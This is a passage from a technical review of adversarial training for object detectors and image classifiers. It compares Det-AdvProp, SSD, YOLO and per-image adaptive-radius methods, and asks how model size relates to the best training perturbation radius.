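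Results from combining Det-AdvProp and AutoAugment also complicate the regularisation account. Chen and colleagues trained detectors with Det-AdvProp and then trained them further with AutoAugment. The public versions of the detectors appear to come from this combination, since release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describe their weights as "AdvProp-AA". According to *Keras EfficientDet*, the public D0 scores 35.1 mAP, 0.8 above vanilla training, compared with gains of 0.1 from AutoAugment alone and 0.4 from Det-AdvProp alone.

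If D0 could tolerate no more regularisation than the targeted attack at ε = 1 provides, adding AutoAugment should have lowered its accuracy. Applying the attack and AutoAugment one after the other may be less demanding than applying both at once, and the extra training may also have helped. The public detectors' scores include the effect of AutoAugment, so they are a poor guide to the effect of the radius.

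### Longer training and a different detector

To test whether Det-AdvProp's gains came from its extra computation, Chen and colleagues ran vanilla training for 900 passes through the data instead of 300. D1 rose from 40.2 to 40.3 mAP and D3 from 46.8 to 47.0, but results on COCO-C and PASCAL VOC did not improve.

With non-targeted attacks, D3 reached 47.6 mAP, well above the longer vanilla run. With targeted attacks at ε = 1, however, D1 and D3 each beat that run by only 0.2 mAP. The gains in the table of radii are therefore even smaller against a baseline with equal computation, and D1's deficit at ε = 2 grows from 0.2 to 0.3 mAP.

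Det-AdvProp also improved RetinaNet, an older one-stage detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone. Training with non-targeted attacks at ε = 1 raised its mAP from 35.6 to 36.1 on clean images and from 17.8 to 19.7 on COCO-C. The same attack made D0 worse, although the two detectors have similar clean accuracy. ResNet-50 alone has about 25 million parameters, more than the whole of D4, so parameter count may be a better guide than accuracy to how strong an attack a detector can tolerate during training. But Chen and colleagues tested only one RetinaNet, so the difference in design could explain the result instead. They expect larger gains with larger backbones but did not test any.

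### YOLO and transformer detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a family of YOLO or transformer detectors at several sizes and several perturbation radii. YOLO is a widely used family of fast one-stage detectors, and DINO is a transformer detector. Both come in several sizes, so the experiment would be possible.

The nearest result comes from *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which varied the radius for DINO, YOLOv5 and FCOS, another one-stage detector. It aimed to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. DINO's results were stable over a wide range of radii. For YOLOv5 and FCOS, small radii removed little of the backdoor, a radius of 8 worked better, and a radius of 32 was worse again. An intermediate radius can therefore work best for other detectors and goals. However,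 the three detectors differ in design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

*Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks eight already trained transformer detectors of known size at a test radius of 8/255, but it does not train them at different radii.

The compute needed for pretraining is one likely obstacle to studying how well YOLO detectors of different sizes resist attacks. *PBCAT* (2025) argues that adversarial training of a detector succeeds only if its backbone has already been trained on adversarial ImageNet images. Such backbones are available for ResNet-50 but not for current YOLO models, which use their own backbones, so an experimenter would first have to train one for each model size. A study of clean accuracy in YOLO detectors should be easier, because Det-AdvProp starts from ordinary classifiers or random weights.

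## Object detectors trained to resist attacks

Det-AdvProp slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, but training a detector to resist attacks lowers that accuracy, often by a lot. Few researchers have checked whether small detectors lose more accuracy than large ones. The most direct evidence comes from two EfficientDets trained at a single radius. The smaller one lost more, but nobody tested either under attack.

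### The cost of robustness at a radius of 8

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang trained SSD, an older one-stage detector, on 300×300-pixel images. Their method uses the max-max rule that Det-AdvProp later adopted, but trains only on attacked images. They chose a perturbation radius of 8/255 because changes of that size were noticeable but not severe.

The table gives their results on PASCAL VOC, with both test attacks at 8/255. The score is mAP, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The COCO scores of the EfficientDets also average over stricter overlaps, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

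| Loss attacked in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Total | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Whichever attack gives the higher total loss | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The full method lowered the detector's score by 24 points on clean images and raised it by 28 to 32 points under attack. The vanilla detector had already fallen to about 4 mAP at a test radius of 2/255. Zhang and Wang tested at radii from 2/255 to 10/255 but trained only at 8/255, so it is unknown how many points the detector would lose on clean images with a smaller training radius.

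On COCO, their method lowered SSD's clean score from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised its score under an attack on both losses from 2.8 to 16.5. They also trained detectors with other backbones, but these differ in design as well as size, and the COCO results don't include scores for the same detectors with standard training.

Later tests with a stronger attack gave less favourable results. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) used 20-step PGD with steps of ε/4, whereas earlier studies had used steps of ε. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes steps of ε can leave a pixel only at its original value or at either edge of its allowed range, while smaller steps can also reach the values in between.

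Under this attack on the classification loss, an SSD trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6, and one trained by attacking the total loss scored 20.7. The rule for choosing between the two attacks therefore gave no clear benefit. Another defence, AARD, kept nearly all of its clean accuracy. Its developers had reported a score of 41.5 under a classification attack, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7.

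### Two EfficientDets at one radius

Chen and colleagues trained D1 and D3 with Zhang and Wang's method at ε = 1, as a baseline for Det-AdvProp. They also trained both detectors with RandAugment. The mAP scores on clean and corrupted images were:

| Training | D1, clean | D3, clean | D1, COCO-C | D3, COCO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 40.2 | 46.8 | 24.4 | 28.8 |
| RandAugment | 39.5 | 47.0 | 25.1 | 29.7 |
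| Adversarial | 38.0 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 29.9 |

Adversarial training lowered clean mAP by 2.2 points for D1 (5.5% of its vanilla score) and 1.5 points for D3 (3.2%). On corrupted images, D1 gained 0.3 points and D3 gained 1.1. The smaller detector, D1, thus lost more and gained less, as the classifier experiments would suggest.

The 0.7 difference between the two clean losses depends on four training runs, and Chen and colleagues report no repeats. If each run had a standard deviation of 0.2 mAP, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.4, so chance could explain it. Alternatively, D1 may tolerate less regularisation of any kind. RandAugment lowered D1's clean score by 0.7 and raised D3's by 0.2, a slightly larger difference between the sizes than adversarial training produced.

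More importantly, COCO-C contains natural corruptions, not attacks, so D1 could have gained as much robustness to attacks as D3, or more, in return for its larger loss of clean accuracy.

Training two model sizes at one radius also cannot show whether the best radius depends on size. For a defence, the best training radius is the one that gives the highest robust accuracy at a fixed test radius. An experimenter could train D1 and D3 at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and test all eight detectors under the same attack at 4/255. The size pattern would hold if D1 did best at a smaller training radius than D3, but would fail if both did best at the same radius, even if D1 lost more clean accuracy at every radius.

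### Starting from a robust backbone

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and detection datasets are small. The usual PASCAL VOC training set has 16,551 images, and even COCO has less than a tenth as many as ImageNet. Li and colleagues therefore started with backbones that other researchers had trained as classifiers on adversarial ImageNet images. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, with the backbone's learning rate reduced by a factor of ten.

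Li and colleagues trained their detectors at a radius of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC and 4/255 on COCO. They do not state the radius used to pre-train the backbones, but it was probably 4/255, which they describe as the common attack setting on ImageNet. If so, the PASCAL VOC detectors started from backbones trained at half the radius used for the detectors. Shaeiri and colleagues similarly started training at a large radius from networks already robust at a smaller one.

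To find out what the robust backbone contributed, Li and colleagues varied its starting weights and learning rate. The results below are for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC:

| Backbone's starting weights | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training on clean images | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
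| From adversarial training | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| From adversarial training | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| From adversarial training | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

With standard training, the detector scored 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under attack. With the frozen backbone, it came within about two points of the best robust score, so most of the robustness carried over from the classifier. Training at the full learning rate removed nearly all of this advantage. The drop depended on the optimiser, since a detector trained at the full rate with a different optimiser still scored 29.0 under attack.

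Detector training may similarly have overwritten what Chen and colleagues' AdvProp classifiers had learned from adversarial images.

Li and colleagues gave detectors with ordinary backbones ten times as much adversarial training on the detection data, but the detectors' robust accuracy levelled off well below that of the team's own method, which uses a robust backbone.

On COCO, robust backbones raised the scores of three very different detectors under a classification attack from about 18 to 25–28. They also recovered 4 to 11 points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two versions of another backbone, ConvNeXt-T, whose robust accuracies on ImageNet were 44.4% and 48.8%. Detectors built on the more robust version scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under attack, so part of the classifier's improvement carried over to the detectors.

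### Which part of a detector needs the capacity

ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 have about the same number of parameters, but detectors with a ConvNeXt-T backbone scored 4 to 7 points higher under attack. Backbone design can therefore matter a good deal even when size is nearly constant.

How parameters are distributed within a detector also matters. Li and colleagues added three blocks of layers to ConvNeXt-T and made the detection-specific parts of each detector smaller. Faster R-CNN shrank from 45.3 million to 38.5 million parameters, yet its score rose from 55.4 to 56.5 on clean images and from 32.4 to 33.3 under attack. The other two detectors, whose total size hardly changed, also improved on both. A detector's total parameter count may therefore be a poor guide to the radius it can handle.

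Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters because the effect of an attack grows from layer to layer, so a network should suppress it early. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on 100 ImageNet classes and adversarially trained half of its layers at a time. Training the earlier half gave 80.6% clean accuracy and 38.6% under PGD at 4/255. Training the later half gave 76.2% and only 9.9%. The two halves had about the same number of parameters, so the difference came from their position in the network.

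### Would robust backbones help small detectors?

A small detector with an ordinary backbone has to learn both robust features and the detection task from the same limited set of images. A robust backbone would already have these features. The frozen ResNet-50 result makes this plausible, because the rest of the detector needed only modest help from the backbone during training.

Li and colleagues did not test the idea on small detectors. The ResNet-50 backbone has about 23 million parameters and the ConvNeXt-T backbone about 28 million, so each is larger than the entire EfficientDet-D4 detector. A backbone for EfficientDet-D0 would have to be much smaller, because that whole detector has 3.9 million parameters.

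If a small backbone lacks the capacity to resist attacks at 4/255, that limit would already apply during pre-training, which makes up for a shortage of data but does not add capacity. Pre-training could help large detectors more, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size had a clearer effect on classifiers when extra images were available. Pre-training the backbones of D0 to D5 at two or more radii, then training all the detectors at the same radius, would show which sizes benefit and whether small ones need pre-training at a smaller radius.

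### Small detectors trained at a radius of 1

Small detectors can become fairly robust to at least one kind of attack when trained at a small radius. *Underload* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that slow a detector down by making it report thousands of objects that do not exist. The false detections overload the step that removes duplicate boxes, because its running time grows with the square of the number of boxes. This is a serious problem for the limited processors in cars and drones.

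Wang and colleagues trained three YOLO detectors at ε = 1/255 with an attack on the objectness loss, which measures how well a detector distinguishes objects from background. They concentrated the changes on the background, where false objects appear most easily. The table shows PASCAL VOC scores on clean images and under Overload, one of the slowing attacks:

| Detector | Clean, vanilla | Clean, defended | Overload, vanilla | Overload, defended |
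|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | 55.8 | 48.5 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |

None of the three detectors collapsed, and YOLOv5s lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on clean images. On a small onboard computer, the defence raised the processing rate under attack from 13 to 43 images per second. But the detectors come from three generations of YOLO, so the differences in how much clean accuracy they lost are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

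The test attacks had a limit of 70 on their Euclidean length, so the training and test radii are in different norms. Wang and colleagues also varied the test limit for YOLOv5s. Under Overload, the scores were:

| Limit on Euclidean length | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 71.8 | 66.1 | 51.2 | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| Defended | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 59.3 | 53.3 |

At the smallest perturbation limit, the vanilla detector was still more accurate than the adversarially trained one. For detectors of any size, the defence is worth using only if the designer expects stronger attacks.

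Wang and colleagues also tried Zhang and Wang's method as a baseline, presumably at the same training radius of 1/255. It lowered the clean COCO score of YOLOv5s by 10.8 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same method lowered D1's score by 2.2 points. The YOLO score uses the more lenient overlap threshold, and the two teams trained their detectors differently. Because the results differ so much between studies, comparing model sizes requires detectors from one family, trained with the same procedure.

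### Strong attacks and mixed training sets

An attack with a larger radius is not necessarily more damaging or more visible. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) measured several recent attacks on a common scale. OSFD changed no pixel value by more than 7 levels, while EBAD had a limit of 10. Yet OSFD altered the images more on a measure designed to match human perception, with a distance of 0.19 compared with 0.11 for EBAD. Some attacks also use ε to mean the size of each step instead of the total change.

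Winter and colleagues then continued training Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on images altered by these attacks. A mixture of strong attacks with different goals, such as misplacing boxes and changing labels, made the detectors more robust than any single attack did. If small detectors cannot fit strong attacks, they might do better with a weaker mixture. The comparison does not test this, because it includes only one version of each detector.

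### Whether larger detectors are harder to fool without a defence

Large detectors may have some advantage even before adversarial training. In the 2024 experiments with distortion-aware attacks, larger detectors with standard training were harder to fool. But those attacks continued until they succeeded, whereas a robustness test limits the perturbation to a fixed radius. A detector that takes more steps to fool may still fail completely within that radius.

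The advantage can be small. On COCO, the three vanilla detectors of Li and colleagues scored above 60 on clean images but below 2 under a classification attack with a perturbation radius of 4/255.

Results are more mixed when attacks are built on one detector and applied to another. Winter and colleagues used OSFD to create images that fooled YOLOv3, then tested other detectors on them. Three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones lost about 90% of their mAP, while DINO, which has a much larger transformer backbone, lost 27%. DINO's size may have helped, but so may its design, which differs greatly from YOLOv3's. An attacker with access to DINO itself could do more damage than these transferred images did.

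## Methods that vary the radius during training or between images

Training with a fixed radius requires the network to resist equally large perturbations on every image, even on images where it cannot. Several methods weaken the attack or shrink the radius for images on which the network fails. If small networks do badly because a fixed radius is too large for them on many images, these methods should help small networks more than large ones. All of the methods are meant to improve robustness, so their developers compare them at fixed test radii, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

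### Stopping the attack after a mistake

Ordinary PGD goes on raising the loss after the network has already made a mistake. By the last step, the altered images of one class may lie among those of another, which makes the classes hard to separate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training, which ends the attack soon after the first mistake. For each image, the attack runs as follows:

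1. Start from the unaltered image and check the network's answer.
2. While the answer is correct, take another PGD step within the ball.
3. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after K steps in any case.

Suppose the radius is 8/255, K is 10 and each step is 0.007, or about 1.8 levels. If the network first misclassifies the image after three steps, no pixel moves more than 5.4 levels with τ = 0, or 7.1 levels with τ = 1. Ordinary PGD, which corresponds to τ = K, can move a pixel by the full 8. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, τ = 0 leaves it unchanged.

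A weak network makes mistakes sooner, so it trains on weaker attacks even at the same radius. In principle, this could adapt the attack to the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks took more steps as training went on and the networks became more robust.

They tried every τ from 0 to 10, with five runs each, on ResNet-18 and an eight-layer network called Small CNN. Clean accuracy fell as τ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off above about τ = 2 in both networks, so the same small τ would suit either.

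### Larger training radii at different network sizes

Zhang and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255). With ordinary PGD training, robust accuracy rose slightly and then dropped sharply as the radius grew, and training essentially failed above 0.06 (about 15/255). On the SVHN house-number dataset, it failed above 0.03. Friendly training kept more clean accuracy, and its advantage widened at larger radii. It also stayed robust to PGD at larger radii, although with τ = 3 its accuracy dropped above 0.09.

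Part of that robustness may be specific to PGD, because both ordinary and friendly training did poorly against the C&W attack above a training radius of about 0.075. The form of C&W used here raises the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one instead of raising the usual loss.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Small CNN and again concluded that early stopping allows a larger training radius. However, the failure points they state are for ResNet-18, so the results support the method at both sizes but do not establish that the smaller network fails at a smaller radius. The two networks also differ in design, since only ResNet-18 has residual connections.

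Their results for wide residual networks include a comparison within one design. They combined early stopping with TRADES, trained networks of 34 and 58 layers at two radii, and tested all four at about 8/255:

| Layers | Training radius | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8/255 | 86.4% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| 34 | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| 58 | 8/255 | 87.1% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
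| 58 | 16/255 | 85.3% | 58.4% | 55.9% |

Doubling the training radius lowered clean accuracy slightly less in the deeper network (1.8 points against 2.0) and raised robust accuracy slightly more. These differences are too small to trust, because the standard deviations for the 34-layer network reach half a point. With a different training loss, MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images, accuracy under the C&W attack rose more in the shallower network. Both networks are also large for CIFAR-10, and a size effect would be easier to see in networks that perform poorly at 8/255.

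Early stopping seems to make a large training radius more useful. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. A 32-layer wide network scored 89.3% and 46.1% with friendly training at the same radius, and 87.0% and 49.9% with friendly training at 16/255.

### A separate radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a radius for every training image and adjust it on each pass through the data. The program attacks the image at the old radius plus a small amount γ. If the network withstands this, the larger radius becomes the trial value. Otherwise the program tries the old radius, and if the network fails there too, the trial value is the old radius minus γ. The stored radius then moves part of the way towards the trial value:

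$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{trial}}$$

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 levels and β is 0.1. If an image has a radius of 8, the method attacks it at 9.9. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the new radius is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 8.19. If the network fails at both 9.9 and 8, the trial value is 6.1 and the new radius is 7.81. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack are used for training unaltered.

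Balaji and colleagues began with a few passes at a fixed radius of 8, because an untrained network's random predictions would make all the radii shrink at once. The average radius later settled at about 11, with some images' radii well above 8 and others below it.

The table compares this method with a fixed radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is for PGD with 1,000 steps at the same radius.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
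|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

Clean accuracy rose by about the same amount for both networks, roughly 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. (Balaji and colleagues elsewhere give 90.7% instead of 91.3% for the wide network.) ResNet-18 should have gained more if the fixed radius had been a particular problem for the smaller network, but it did not. It also lost slightly more robust accuracy on both datasets.

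Residual networks of three depths on ImageNet give a cleaner test of size. Here the fixed radius was 16/255, and the attacks were targeted. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using adaptive radii instead:

| Network | Clean | Test radius 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +11.7 | +10.6 | +5.5 | −4.8 | −13.1 |
| ResNet-101 | +9.9 | +8.7 | +3.6 | −6.8 | −15.2 |
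| ResNet-152 | +10.2 | +9.2 | +4.5 | −4.9 | −12.6 |

ResNet-50 gained the most clean accuracy, which fits the idea that a large fixed radius harms smaller networks more. But ResNet-152 gained more than ResNet-101, so the gain does not shrink steadily with size. All three networks lost a lot of robustness at 16/255, so the adaptive method is a worse choice at every size when robustness at that radius is needed.

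A smaller fixed radius might have given a similar gain in clean accuracy for a similar loss in robust accuracy. Balaji and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by training at fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255, and their method did better than the resulting trade-off curve. On ImageNet, they compared their method only with a fixed radius of 16/255.

### Training at the edge of what the network can resist

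The margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the margin itself as the training radius. Their ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x,y)\big) + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} L(\theta,x,y)$$

where $d_\theta(x,y)$ is the margin, and $d_{\max}$ is a limit beyond which training stops trying to enlarge it. Here β is only a weight for the loss on misclassified images.

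Finding the margin exactly is impractical, so the program approximates it. It runs PGD at the radius stored for the image, then searches along the line from the clean image through the attacked one for the point where the network's prediction changes. If the stored radius is 6 levels and the attack succeeds, the program searches between 0 and 6. If the prediction changes at 4, the program trains on the image at that point and stores 4 for the next pass. If the attack fails, the program searches outwards from 6. Images whose margin exceeds $d_{\max}$ contribute only their clean loss. As in Balaji and colleagues' method, the program does not attack misclassified images.

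Ding and colleagues proved that training at a fixed radius raises a lower bound on the margin if the radius is no larger than the margin. If the radius is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. Suppose an image has a margin of 3 levels and the training radius is 8. An update could make the network less confident in its mistake at 8 levels while reducing the margin to 2. The training loss would fall even though the image had become easier to attack.

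Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05, measured by Euclidean length, after training at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. The fixed radius had evidently left many of the harder images with little or no margin while giving the easier ones larger margins than they needed.

The accuracies below are for a 28-layer wide residual network under a combination of direct PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other networks:

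| Training | Setting (levels) | Clean | Test radius 8/255 | Test radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | ε = 8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed radius | ε = 16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Fixed radius | ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Max-margin | d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Max-margin | d_max = 20 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% |
| Max-margin | d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

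A poor choice of $d_{\max}$ does far less harm than a poor choice of ε. Raising ε from 8 to 24 reduced the network to guessing, though increasing the radius gradually avoided this. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by only about four points, because training does not require a margin of 32 levels for images that cannot reach it.

That tolerance would be useful for a model family, since one generous limit might work for every size. But Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of only one size. Their method also did not beat every fixed-radius method. A published TRADES network scored 84.9% on clean images and 52.9% at 8/255, though it was probably larger than their networks.

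### Changing the label along with the radius

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts every image at a radius of zero. On each pass, it attacks the image at its current radius plus a constant η. If the network withstands the attack, the radius increases by η, up to a maximum. Otherwise it stays the same. The network trains on the attacked image in both cases, so choosing the radius requires no extra attack. Unlike Balaji and colleagues' rule, this one never lowers the radius.

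The method also makes the label less certain as the radius grows. An image that lies on the boundary between two classes should arguably get a probability of one half for each, not full confidence in its original class. If y is the original label, written as a probability of 1 for the correct class, the new label is

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where u is a random set of class probabilities and c controls the strength of the effect. If cε is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.82 on average. Cheng and colleagues found that varying the radius without changing the labels did not work well.

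Cheng and colleagues report 93.5% clean accuracy for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% after vanilla training and at most 91.3% for other defences. At 8/255 they report 73% accuracy under PGD and 71% under C&W, up from earlier bests of 58.6% and 56.8%. These robust accuracies need a stronger test because they are close to the record that Bartoldson and colleagues set four years later under AutoAttack, with far more training data. Cheng and colleagues also note that label smoothing tends to help more against PGD than against C&W.

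A network that scores well under PGD can score much lower under stronger attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a network with MART that scored 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under a stronger combination of attacks.

A smaller experiment by Cheng and colleagues is more informative about the fixed radius. They trained VGG-16 at three radii and tested it at the smallest:

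| Training radius | Training images, attacked at 0.01 | Test images, attacked at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% |

The network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly at every radius, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the lower accuracy on test images at radius 0.03. A large fixed radius can apparently harm generalisation even in a network big enough to fit the attacked training images, and enlarging the network would not necessarily solve this.

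### When a large change alters the object

Balaji and colleagues argue that some images cannot keep their label at the usual radii, whatever the network. They show CIFAR-10 images with small assigned radii that visibly turn into another class when changed by 8 to 16 levels, including a bird that starts to look like a deer. Images with large assigned radii still show the same object after a change of 16 levels. Bartoldson and colleagues later found consistent results when people looked at successful attacks at 8/255.

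If the altered image shows a deer, a smaller radius is right for that image at every model size. If it still shows a bird but a small network cannot recognise it, a larger network might. The rules for setting the radius depend only on whether the attack succeeds, so they do not distinguish between these cases. Comparing the radii that a small and a large network assign to the same images would help to separate them. Ambiguous images should get small radii from both networks, while images that only the small network lacks the capacity to recognise should get larger radii from the large one.

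Researchers have no simple way to calculate the largest sensible radius for photographs. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even when the distribution of images and labels is fully known, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They derived limits on the radius only for simple artificial distributions.

### Training slightly above the test radius

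A much simpler change is to keep one radius for all images but set it a little above the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network with 36 million parameters at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255. They did this on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images:

| Training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
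| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the larger radii raised robust accuracy by 0.85 and 1.01 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.72 and 1.25 points. The difference between the two drops in clean accuracy is probably noise, since clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over ten baseline runs. Robust accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so its gains are probably real.

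The gains in robust accuracy with the extra images, 0.31 and 0.36 points, are less certain. The baseline is an average over ten runs, while the result for each larger radius is the better of two runs on held-out images, which gives the larger radii a slight advantage. TRADES did not benefit similarly from a larger radius, perhaps because it already has a weight that balances clean and robust accuracy.

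The useful range of training radii above the test radius seems narrow for ordinary adversarial training. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 barely changed accuracy at 8/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. The best ratio of training radius to test radius may well depend on model size, but Gowal and colleagues varied the radius on only one network. They kept the CIFAR-10 radius at 8/255 in all their experiments with larger networks, which had up to 267 million parameters.

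### New settings in place of the radius

Each method still requires choices, and only two of them come with comparisons across sizes of one design:

| Method | Settings to choose | Networks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly training | Radius, τ and when to raise it, number and size of steps | Small CNN, ResNet-18, wide networks of 32, 34 and 58 layers |
| Instance-adaptive training | Starting radius, γ, β, length of the first phase | ResNet-18, a wide network, ResNet-50, 101 and 152 |
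| Max-margin training | d_max, weight of the clean loss | One size on CIFAR-10 |
| Customised training | η, c, maximum radius | VGG-16, a wide network |
| Training above the test radius | Multiple of the test radius | One wide network |

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes margin methods whose loss has similar settings, namely a minimum margin to maintain and a weight λ for the margin term.

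Replacing one setting with several is still worthwhile if the new ones need less adjustment, and there is some evidence that they do. Balaji and colleagues used the same γ, β and starting radius for ResNet-18 and the much wider network, and both improved. The three ImageNet networks also shared their settings. But none of these networks is as small as the ones that collapse on MNIST, and the opening phase at a fixed radius comes when narrow networks are most likely to get stuck. Leaving that phase out raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered its robust accuracy from 41.2% to 38.1%.

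These methods help less when the aim is clean accuracy. With adaptive radii, ResNet-18 remained about 7 points below the 94.2% it reached with vanilla training. AdvProp and Det-AdvProp already exceed vanilla training with one small radius for a whole model family, and tuning that radius to model size adds little. Setting the radius for each image could still bring gains that tuning by model size misses, but such a method would have to keep AdvProp's separate normalisation layers and use accuracy on unaltered images as its measure of success.
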